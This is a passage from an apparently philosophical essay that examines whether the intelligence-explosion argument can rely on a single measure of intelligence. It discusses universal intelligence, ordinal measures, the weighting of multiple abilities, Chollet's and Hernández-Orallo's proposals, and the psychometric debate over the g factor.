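Ord is mainly interested in the last claim, which mathematicians would call a singularity. If G = 1/(1 − t), where t is time, then G is 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. Its base-10 logarithm is only 1 and 3 at those times, but both G and its logarithm become infinite at t = 1. Whether growth is "faster than exponential", however, depends on whether we measure a quantity or its logarithm, because when the logarithm grows exponentially, the quantity grows faster than exponentially.

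Chalmers's induction contains no dates, so it can keep only this table's claim that G eventually exceeds every number. That is the hardest version of the conclusion to believe. A version with finitely many generations is easier to accept, but over a finite range two similar measures can differ by any amount. (Ord acknowledges that his own classification depends on behaviour at infinity, and that real growth will probably depart from the models before then.) We can avoid this difficulty by specifying a capability to be reached instead of a multiple by which intelligence grows. For example, whether the fiftieth machine designs computer chips better than every existing firm does not depend on the scale used. But the argument then needs evidence about those fifty steps in particular, which a general law of proportion no longer supplies.

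Even an infinite score may be unimpressive. A system's mean time between failures, for example, becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%. Ord compares this with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is roughly the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean flawless performance on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, however long the task. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

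### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Some measures do have a meaningful zero and unit. Υ, the measure based on Hutter's definition of intelligence, is the most general of those proposed for machines. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter derive it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
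- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, i.e. the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

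The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in an average. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents score higher for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to tell which of two more sophisticated agents has the higher Υ. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

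Υ is an expected reward, so a ratio of 2 means twice the expected reward, which is the kind of meaning premise (i) needs. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine alters K by at most a constant number of bits, which Legg and Hutter find reassuring. However, K appears in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can multiply the weight of an environment by about a million.

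Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can drastically change agents' scores. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and the other leads to no reward. The theory permits a set of weights that gives this environment 99.9% of the total, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Similar constructions can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. They can also bring AIXI, which has the highest score under the original weights, arbitrarily close to zero. A change of reference machine can therefore reverse the order of two agents as well as change the ratio of their scores. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone finds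 a natural reference machine. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but they report that the one serious attempt to define a natural one failed.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness turned the formula into a test by sampling random programs from a simple reference machine and using them as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small modifications to the machine made no qualitative difference. They tried no other machine, and because the first one worked, they had some hope that it was not special. This is modest evidence that reasonable choices of machine rank agents in a reasonable order. Premise (i) also needs stable ratios between scores, which qualitative agreement does not guarantee.

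*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the different objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. If that is right, two machines that had both mastered the simple environments would have nearly equal scores, even if one could do much that the other could not.

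No change of reference machine removes the ceiling on Υ, and any measure with a ceiling leaves room for only so many generations of growth by a fixed ratio δ. If M is the ceiling and G₀ the human score, the score after n generations is δⁿ × G₀. This can't be greater than M, so

n ≤ log(M/G₀)/log δ.

On a scale with a maximum of 1, if each generation scores 10% higher than the last, there can be at most 72 generations after humans if humans score 0.001, 24 if they score 0.1, and 7 if they score 0.5.

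This result is pure arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether machines will stop improving. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to the maximum of Υ without reaching it, for example by storing AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. Dividing Υ by its distance from the maximum therefore gives a scale with no top, on which computable agents could in principle keep doubling their scores forever. There could still be a limit on the machines themselves, and Ord lists several possible sources, including hardware, algorithms and a lack of training data. If one of these means that there is a best machine anyone can build, that machine will be the best on every scale that preserves the order, and the series will end with it.

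### Alexander's ordinal measure

Taking logarithms changes the ratios between systems' scores but not their order. Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proposes a measure that may order systems in a surprising way. On this measure, a machine that knows its successor's code, and knows that the successor believes only truths, is always more intelligent than the successor.

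The measure uses ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence, including infinite ones. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ordinals. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and much larger ones. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0, and a program that prints that program represents 1. A program represents the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it prints, so a program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end represents ω. To get further, one has to notice the pattern in all the previous steps and go beyond it. Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes strictly greater intelligence.

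His idealised agents know only truths, draw every logical consequence of what they know, and have unlimited time to list their knowledge. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal represented by a program that the agent knows represents an ordinal.

Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B is truthful. From the code, A can work out a program P that prints every program B knows to represent an ordinal. Because B is truthful, A knows that these programs do represent ordinals, and can infer that P represents one too. P's ordinal is the smallest one above all of B's, which is B's level of intelligence. A's level must be higher than any ordinal A knows in this way, so A is more intelligent than B.

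Alexander applies this to the intelligence explosion. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it designs and would want that machine to have no false mathematical beliefs. If the designer knows that it has succeeded, the machine is less intelligent than the designer by his measure, and the explosion fails at the first step. For readers who reject the measure, he also shows without it that there can be no infinite chain of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. Such a sequence can have any finite length, though, so this result is compatible with a hundred generations.

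The argument has exceptions. Alexander points out that two designers could each write part of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other, so that neither knew the whole. A more ordinary exception is a developer who trains a neural network and has all of its code but does not know that everything it asserts is true. Alexander claims only that an explosion is not inevitable.

A bigger reservation is that the measure ignores time. By Alexander's measure, a programmer who writes a theorem-proving program and knows it to be sound is more intelligent than the program, even if it finds in an hour what would take her a thousand years, because the idealised version of her has unlimited time. People care about an intelligence explosion because of what machines might do in a limited time, so this is a poor choice of G for the argument, but it does show that the choice matters. Rescaling a measure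 without changing the order doesn't affect whether people can create a system with more G than they have, but that claim can still be true of one reasonable-looking measure and false of another.

Alexander also points out that measuring intelligence with real numbers assumes that a series of machines, each scoring at least 1 more than the last, must eventually overtake any given system. With ordinal numbers, the scores can rise by 1 forever without reaching ω. Alexander imagines a master agent that designs better and better sub-agents while deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. Chalmers's parameters take real values, and his proof relies on this to conclude that δⁿ exceeds any number.

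### A 33-million-fold increase

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad infers that if intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972. He uses this figure to show what anyone who believes in such proportionality would have to accept. He argues that anyone who does accept it must say in what sense of "intelligence" an increase of this size has taken place. They must also explain why intelligence in that sense brings a proportionate ability to design intelligent systems, and why a few more orders of magnitude would give machines the extraordinary powers that people predict.

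These demands are reasonable, since the transistor record alone can be described as a 33-million-fold increase, as 25 doublings, or as a roughly threefold rise in the base-10 logarithm, from 3.5 to 11.1.

The first demand also applies to Thorstad's own evidence. To argue against sustained growth, he cites findings that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in several fields, including Elo ratings at chess and Go. He invites his opponents to produce a plausible metric that shows exponential improvement, and says that nobody has. For chess and Go, Bradley–Terry strength is such a metric, because a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in strength. His other examples, such as weather prediction, would each still need a natural scale. Bradley–Terry strength also doesn't meet the second demand. If one chess program is ten times as strong as another, its odds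 of beating the weaker program are 10 to 1, but this ratio doesn't measure whether either program could design a better one.

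## Whether many abilities can be put into one order

Chess strength is a single ability, so we can rank chess programs by it even though the size of the gaps between them depends on the scale. A measure of general intelligence has to combine many abilities, so the order of two systems that are good at different things may depend on how much weight each ability gets.

### Weights and partial orders

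Suppose that system A scores 90 in programming and 40 in social judgement, and system B scores 60 and 65. If both abilities count equally, A averages 65 and B averages 62.5, so A ranks as more intelligent. If programming has a weight of 0.4 and social judgement a weight of 0.6, A scores 60 and B scores 63, so B ranks higher. The two systems tie when programming has a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45, and A leads above that weight. We cannot determine whether the weight should be above or below that point by testing A and B further, because people who disagree about the weights may agree completely about what each system can do.

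One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. It then has the higher average whatever positive weights we choose. System C, with scores of 95 and 45, dominates A but not B, which has better social judgement. Ranking by dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as A and B, incomparable. Being incomparable is different from being tied, because if A and B were equally intelligent, C would have to rank above B as well as A.

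A single score cannot represent two systems as incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Chalmers's G assigns a positive number to every cognitive system, so using it presupposes that any two systems can be compared.

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of abilities grows. If two systems' scores on n abilities are independent, and each system is equally likely to be ahead on any one of them, the probability that one system dominates the other is 2^(1−n), which is 1/2 for two abilities and 1/512 for ten. With many abilities, dominance is therefore common only if a system that is better at one tends to be better at the others. Whether one system dominates another also depends on how finely we divide abilities. Suppose A's 90 in programming is an average of 98 for finding errors and 82 for designing software, while C scores 95 for both. Then C no longer dominates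 A, because A is better at finding errors.

People can sometimes agree on how to rank two systems without agreeing on exact weights, even if neither system dominates the other. If system D scores 50 and 45, A is ahead of D whenever programming has a weight above 1/9. Everyone who gives programming more than 1/9 of the weight will therefore rank A above D, although A doesn't dominate D.

### The case against linear models

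The weighting problem is central to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), in which Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the linear model. They imagine someone who divides cognition into types of task, gives each type a weight, measures a system's performance and combines the results into one score. The formula might give a low score to any system that fails badly at important tasks, however well it does elsewhere. One such formula, "Model X", might assign a system an intelligence of 3.56. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and yields a very different result.

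The online post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes three systems by their social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores are (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5), so no system does at least as well as another on all three scales. The post takes a system's power to be the product of its scores, which gives 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500 and puts the specialist first. Ranking the systems by their lowest score instead puts the all-rounder first, though both methods are reasonable ways to penalise one-sidedness.

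Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a measurable capacity underlying performance in many domains would partly solve the problem, since a good test would then be one that measured it. But they doubt that such a capacity exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people are predisposed to perform various specific intellectual operations and lack an all-purpose mechanism. For example, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs with solving verbal puzzles. They add that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, which obviously does not establish that the models have human-level general intelligence.

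They build on the work of Susan Schneider, who distinguishes two kinds of "hyperintelligent" AI. A superintelligence exceeds human ability in virtually every domain of interest, while a savant system is superhuman in at least one respect and below ordinary human ability in others. Her examples of savant systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which greatly surpassed people at some things but struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Schneider warns that people who expect machines to become just like us before they become superintelligent may be caught off guard. Her warning does not depend on particular deficits like poor counting, which may disappear in later models.

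Someone who believes in a linear scale can accept most of this. On such a scale, a machine on its way to superintelligence must pass through a human level of overall intelligence, but it need not have a human mix of strengths and weaknesses then. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to hikers who must all pass the three-quarter mark on the way up a mountain, though not by the same path. They reject the comparison because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

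They call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of abilities is unfamiliar to us. An image classifier may recognise objects reliably under a wide range of conditions and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They take such a mistake to show only that the classifier has a particular weakness, much as people are fooled by optical illusions. If intelligence were linear, they argue, a single mistake like this would show that the classifier was nowhere near our level.

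This is a good argument against exact scores and against asking for the date when AI will reach human level, but it is less persuasive against comparisons in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When nearly all plausible metrics rank two systems the same way, that ranking is not arbitrary, even if any particular score would be.

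Good's definition also escapes the objection. An ultraintelligent machine dominates every person by surpassing them at every intellectual activity, so we can rank it above us without weighing programming against social judgement. However, savant systems suggest that machines might become extremely powerful without meeting the definition. The definition also provides no way to compare a machine that meets it with that machine's successors.

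### Who chooses the weights

Dennett's charge of anthropocentrism can be read as an objection to the choice of weights. Chalmers defends human-centred measures, but replies that the argument may also succeed with a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise. He adds that Dennett gives no reason to deny any of the argument's premises.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a stronger version of the charge, because they also criticise the alternative of listing and weighting all tasks without bias. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and we might score poorly on a test designed by a species that could. But they think the alternative would either be hopeless or produce many different, equally plausible composites.

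Human concerns do not determine one set of weights, and this matters more to the explosion argument than human bias does. A software company and a mediation service might both judge A and B by human standards and still rank them differently.

Two other commentators on Chalmers's paper raise doubts that bear less directly on the ordering of abilities. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn thinks intelligence is more than information processing and that AI will lack a crucial factor, culture. Chalmers answers that we can place an AI in an environment with other intelligent systems. This shows that machines could have a culture, but it also adds an ability to consider when ranking them, because a system that works well alone may be worse than another at working in a group. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggests that we probably live in a simulation, and that its creators are likely to destroy us before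 we build anything that could threaten them. That would stop the series of machines without making them harder to rank.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no system can be more intelligent than another in general. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) summarises them as implying that any two optimisation algorithms (procedures that search for the best solution to a problem) perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

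A small example about prediction shows why. A program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. Each two-digit beginning occurs in two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one string and wrong for the other. Every rule, such as "repeat the last digit" or "switch to the other digit", is therefore right for exactly four of the eight strings.

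This result depends on counting all the strings equally. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each occur 35% of the time and the other six strings 5% of the time each. Then "repeat" is right 80% of the time and "switch" only 20%. Chollet points out that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks relevant in our universe do not fit this assumption. One way to replace it is to give more weight to simpler environments, as Legg and Hutter do.

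*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems more quickly, arguing that we only need systems that perform well in most environments. This isn't quite right, because if all the strings count equally, no rule does well on most of them either. A better reply to the theorems is that some environments are much more likely than others.

So the theorems are compatible with large differences in general ability in the actual world. They don't show that such differences would put all systems in one order, because the average now depends on how often each problem occurs, and systems that live in different places or do different jobs face different problems. The example also suggests that one system can be better than another at everything only if we limit which problems count. Over all eight strings, no rule dominates a different one, because wherever two rules disagree, each is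 right for one of the two strings. If only 000 and 111 ever occurred, "repeat" would dominate "switch".

### Generality relative to a scope of tasks

Chollet builds such a limit into the definition of intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, taking account of three further factors:

- priors, which are the knowledge built into the system;
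- experience, such as practice or training data;
- generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the new situations go beyond what the system has already met.

He includes these because a developer can make a system highly skilled at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

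Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. He expects that people's results in running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throwing would all correlate, so we could speak of a general factor of fitness. But nobody would conclude that a very fit person could handle any physical task, since the human body is useless in most of the universe, from the surface of Venus to interstellar space. He thinks human thought is specialised in the same way. Given a few points on a plane, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route that visits them all. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible methods, which is to go to the farthest unvisited point each time.

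He concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always tied to a scope, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He therefore disagrees with Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale, and considers a human frame of reference both necessary and legitimate.

On this view, systems may have an order, but only for a particular purpose. That removes much of the arbitrariness, since nobody has to consider how A and B would perform outside the chosen scope, such as near Jupiter. But the comparison still depends on weights within that scope. Chollet's formal definition includes a function that assigns a value to each level of skill at each task, and he describes this function as a subjective frame of reference. If the scope consists of programming and social judgement, how A compares with B depends on the values this function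 assigns.

Another complication with using Chollet's measure as G is that a system that learns very efficiently may know less than an inefficient one trained on far more data, and so may be the worse engineer. For premise (i) to hold, efficient learners would have to be proportionately better at creating efficient learners, which Chollet's definition does not imply.

### Capability and generality as separate measures

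An average can also hide how evenly a system performs across tasks. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) describes two agents that each average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. Most people would call the first agent more general, but the average does not distinguish them.

Hernández-Orallo proposes two measures, capability and generality, and bases both on the difficulty of tasks. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. The agent's capability is the area under this curve, i.e. the integral of ψ(h) over all difficulties. To obtain generality, we calculate m, the integral of h × ψ(h), which is larger when more of the successes are on difficult tasks. The spread is then

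spread = √(2m − capability²),

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. The table compares such an agent with a patchy one.

| Tasks that the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
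| Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, none beyond | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

An agent can be general in this sense without being very capable. A simple assistant that did every easy task and no hard ones would be perfectly general. An agent can also become more capable without becoming less general, by solving every task up to a higher level of difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo proves that if two agents both have infinite generality, the one with the greater capability solves every task that the other solves. Perfectly general agents therefore form a complete order by dominance, without anyone having to choose weights. For other agents, we can be sure that one dominates another only if we know that it solves everything up to the greatest difficulty at which the other solves anything, so a higher curve is not enough.

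Real agents are not perfectly general, and high capability does not always come with high generality. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, the two measures were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03. Among 48 people who completed letter series, the correlation was 0.36. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions, which are savant systems on a very small scale, reached high capability on the same letter series. They were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on easy series with other patterns.

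Capability does not reliably rank agents like these. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5, and another solves half the tasks up to difficulty 12. Their capabilities are 5 and 6. If we replace each difficulty h with log₂(1 + h), the capabilities become 2.58 and 1.85, and the order reverses. Hernández-Orallo notes that such a rescaling changes the area, and considers some scales more meaningful than others, especially those on which units of difficulty add up.

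Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, adopt a version of this approach for language models. They argue that evaluation should rest on generality and need not assume a fixed set of important tasks or an underlying property called intelligence. They are right that two models with the same average can differ in an important way, as when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But their claim that taking account of difficulty makes results stable when the mixture of tasks changes seems too strong, because at each difficulty the curve is still an average over different kinds of task. Suppose that half the tasks at every difficulty are programming tasks and half are social ones. A model that solves all the programming tasks and none of the social ones then has the same curve as a model that does the reverse. A larger share of programming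 tasks would raise the first model's curve.

The method also needs a ranking of tasks by difficulty that applies to every agent. Schneider's chatbots had trouble counting, which people find easy, and a calculator can easily multiply ten-digit numbers, which people find hard. If we rank tasks by how difficult people find them, a machine with an unfamiliar pattern of abilities will have low generality partly because we chose that ranking.

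### Humans and chimpanzees

Defenders of general intelligence often begin by comparing species, which doesn't require an exact scale. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but humans can learn a vastly greater range of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams largely by instinct. People learned to build both, and then skyscrapers, without an instinct for any of them. Humans have also landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and it would be a strange coincidence if these achievements had no mental abilities in common.

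Humans can rank above chimpanzees in general intelligence without being better at everything. A chimpanzee may well be better at choosing a route through the treetops, as bats are better at interpreting sonar. It is enough that humans rank higher under almost any weighting of abilities that gives a substantial share to learning unfamiliar skills. Chalmers relies on a similar ranking when he says that intelligence, as ordinarily conceived, ranges from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein.

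This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that general intelligence exists only in our theories. It helps less with A and B, because humans and chimpanzees are very far apart, and a measure that separates them may be useless for separating two advanced machines. Culture also accounts for part of the gap. As *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out, human society took a long time to become as powerful as it is now, and did so by building on the past. Landing probes on Mars takes a large community and its recorded knowledge, so the comparison tells us less about what one brain can do than it first appears to.

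### An order along one line of descent

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence can't be what grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion unless the vertical axis of a graph of intelligence against time has a linear ordering. That is correct, but the axis only has to order the machines on the graph. As Chalmers says, one type of system is enough, and his induction compares each machine only with its creator. Octopuses, chess computers and machines from rival lines of development can all be incomparable with the machines in the series without affecting the proof.

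If every machine in the series dominates its creator, the machines can be put in order without choosing weights for their abilities. Dominance carries over from one generation to the next, so the fiftieth machine also dominates the first. Faster hardware would produce such a series, because a copy of a system that merely runs faster is no worse than the original at anything. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

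Adding new abilities to old ones might also work, but this is less certain. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility that different kinds of intelligence interfere with each other, so that combining systems with scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5). The combined system would not dominate either original system.

If successors give up some abilities to gain others, the series needs one standard that stays the same throughout. Suppose that four machines in a row have these scores on three abilities:

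| Machine | Programming | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Each machine is better than its creator at two of the three abilities, but the fourth machine is identical to the first. Scoring the machines with a fixed set of weights would reveal the lack of progress. With equal weights, for example, every machine scores 20.

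A definite purpose can supply such weights. If G is skill in AI research, programming and planning can be weighted by how much each contributes to the finished system, rather than by taste, and experiments could in principle measure those contributions. A narrow G has this advantage over general intelligence. However, the right weights may change as the work changes. Once machines program extremely well, further improvement in programming may contribute little, and the choice of experiments may matter more. If the weights change, the fixed standard has to be the quality of the results.

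Chalmers's definitions need a small change if we use dominance instead of a single number. G′ requires a best possible successor, but if the leading candidates are incomparable, none of them is the best. We could instead require that each system be able to build at least one machine that exceeds it by a given ratio in every relevant ability. This avoids having to weight the abilities, but it is much more demanding than requiring their average to rise.

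The step from people to the first machine is probably the hardest to order, because that machine is likely to be what Schneider calls a savant system, ahead of us in some ways and behind in others. Chalmers allows the series to start from a system other than a human, so the argument can begin with a machine and order only its descendants. The last machines must still be compared with people, but they can be compared separately on each ability that matters, such as medical research or persuasion. The explosion argument therefore does not need a complete order of all possible minds. Without one, though, the conclusion that machines will be "far more intelligent than humans" follows only if they end up far ahead in nearly everything people count as intelligence, and an order among the machines themselves does not guarantee that.

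## What the human g factor shows and what it does not

If systems that were better at one thing were usually better at others too, it would be much easier to rank them and to find one measure that covers many abilities. People show this pattern. Those who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, whether the tests involve words, numbers, shapes or memory. In *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, now called g, that contributes to performance on all the tests. This pattern is the best-known evidence for a single measure of intelligence, which raises the question of whether Chalmers's G could be something like g.

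### How factor analysis extracts g

Suppose that many people take four tests, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that either score fixes the other exactly, and 0 that there is no linear relation between them.)

| | Words | Numbers | Shapes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Numbers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
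| Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

To summarise the four scores in one number, we first rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, is 1. The total variance is then 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores with the greatest possible variance, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the four tests are interchangeable here, each has a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is

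¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5,

where the 4 comes from the tests' own variances and the rest from the twelve entries of 0.5 in the table. The component therefore has 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, no component would have more than 25%.

A component only summarizes the scores. Spearman's theory makes a stronger claim, that each score is the sum of a contribution from g, a contribution from an ability specific to that test, and some random noise. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with g, which are called loadings. In this example each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, so g accounts for half the variance of each test. The component's share is higher because it also includes some of what is specific to each test. If the theory were right, scores on different tests would not correlate among people with the same g. Larger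 data sets showed that they do, so psychologists now usually add several narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability. In a varied set of tests, g accounts for about 40–50% of the variance, according to the psychologist Ian Deary.

### Thomson's sampling model

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, such as skills, habits or pieces of information, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements the test uses. If each test uses a random 500 elements, any two tests share about 250, so their expected correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. More generally, tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂) (Tredoux 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

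Four such tests would produce the table above, and their first component would account for 62.5% of the variance. Yet only about 60 of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all four tests, and no single element would contribute much. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

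In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities, of which only three contributed to every test. A single factor described 47.8% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not support adding a second. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, assigning new abilities to the tests each time, a single factor described 29% of the variance on average.

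Thomson's model has weaknesses as psychology. Shalizi concedes that it makes g look too strong, because real sets of tests fail the statistical test that his simulated set passed. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should call on few elements. Some tests with nothing obvious in common correlate more strongly than tests that look alike. And brain damage sometimes impairs one ability while sparing the rest, which is surprising if most abilities share many elements.

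Tredoux, who defends g, argues that elements that can contribute to any test are just general ability divided into parts. The argument has some merit, since a person with better elements would do better at nearly everything. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to build a more intelligent machine, because they need to know whether to increase one quantity or many.

### Abilities that help one another develop

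Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call mutualism and base on equations that biologists use for species that benefit one another. A child's abilities start out uncorrelated, and each helps the others to grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and these make memory more efficient. Once growth has finished, the level of ability i is

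xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Kᵢ is the level that the ability would reach on its own, given limits such as the speed of neurons, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that it gets from ability j.

In one simulation, each of 1,000 people had 16 abilities with independent values of K that averaged 3, and every M was 0.05. The abilities levelled off at about 12 on average, the correlations between them were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. Some people did better overall because their values of K happened to be higher on average. But two people could reach the same overall level, one through an exceptional K for memory and the other through an exceptional K for language.

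If the abilities help one another strongly enough, growth never stops. With 16 abilities and equal values of M, this happens once M reaches 1/15, or about 0.067. Van der Maas and colleagues consider unlimited growth unrealistic and avoid such values. Their equations resemble Chalmers's idea of joint self-amplification, in which several capacities strengthen one another, but the growth takes place within one mind and doesn't involve building another mind.

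Mutualism implies that g should be weak in early childhood and strengthen as abilities influence one another. Gignac (2013), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this with data on 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests for each age group. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but stressed that the study had important limitations. Kovacs and Conway (2016) offer another account, in which performance on mental tests depends on both general-purpose processes, known mainly from research on working memory, and more specific ones.

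### Shalizi's argument that g is an artifact

Shalizi argues that a general factor shows only that the tests correlate positively. If every correlation in a table is positive, a mathematical theorem guarantees a leading factor that is positively related to every test. This factor is often large. When Shalizi generated a thousand sets of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. He adds that psychologists design intelligence tests to correlate with existing ones, so a general factor is bound to keep appearing.

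*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, accepts the theorem but disputes the claim about test design. The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test regarded g as a statistical artifact, yet the correlations between its 29 subtests were all positive, from 0.046 to 0.728. When the same people took 42 tests from three sets, all 861 correlations were positive. Even 27 tasks based on Jean Piaget's work on child development, which he never intended as a test of individual differences, had a strong general factor in a sample of 150 children. This evidence suggests that the positive correlations are a fact about people and not just a result of how psychologists choose tests, although it doesn't show that the correlations have a single cause.

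Dalliard also cites a finding by Wendy Johnson and colleagues that the g factors from those three sets of tests were statistically indistinguishable. Dalliard thinks this contradicts Thomson's model because the model implies a different g for each set. But the model doesn't imply this if all the tests draw on the same pool of elements. Suppose two sets each contain 14 tests, and each test uses a random half of the pool. The expected correlation between people's total scores on the two sets is then 14/15, or 0.93, the same as if a single factor made the tests correlate at 0.5. The finding does count against any theory on which different sets of tests measure largely separate abilities.

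In a LessWrong post also titled *g, a Statistical Myth*, a commentator thinks Dalliard reads Shalizi uncharitably, but would find Shalizi's argument more convincing if Shalizi offered a credible theory that fits the data without anything like g. Mutualism is meant to be such a theory, though Gignac's result casts some doubt on it.

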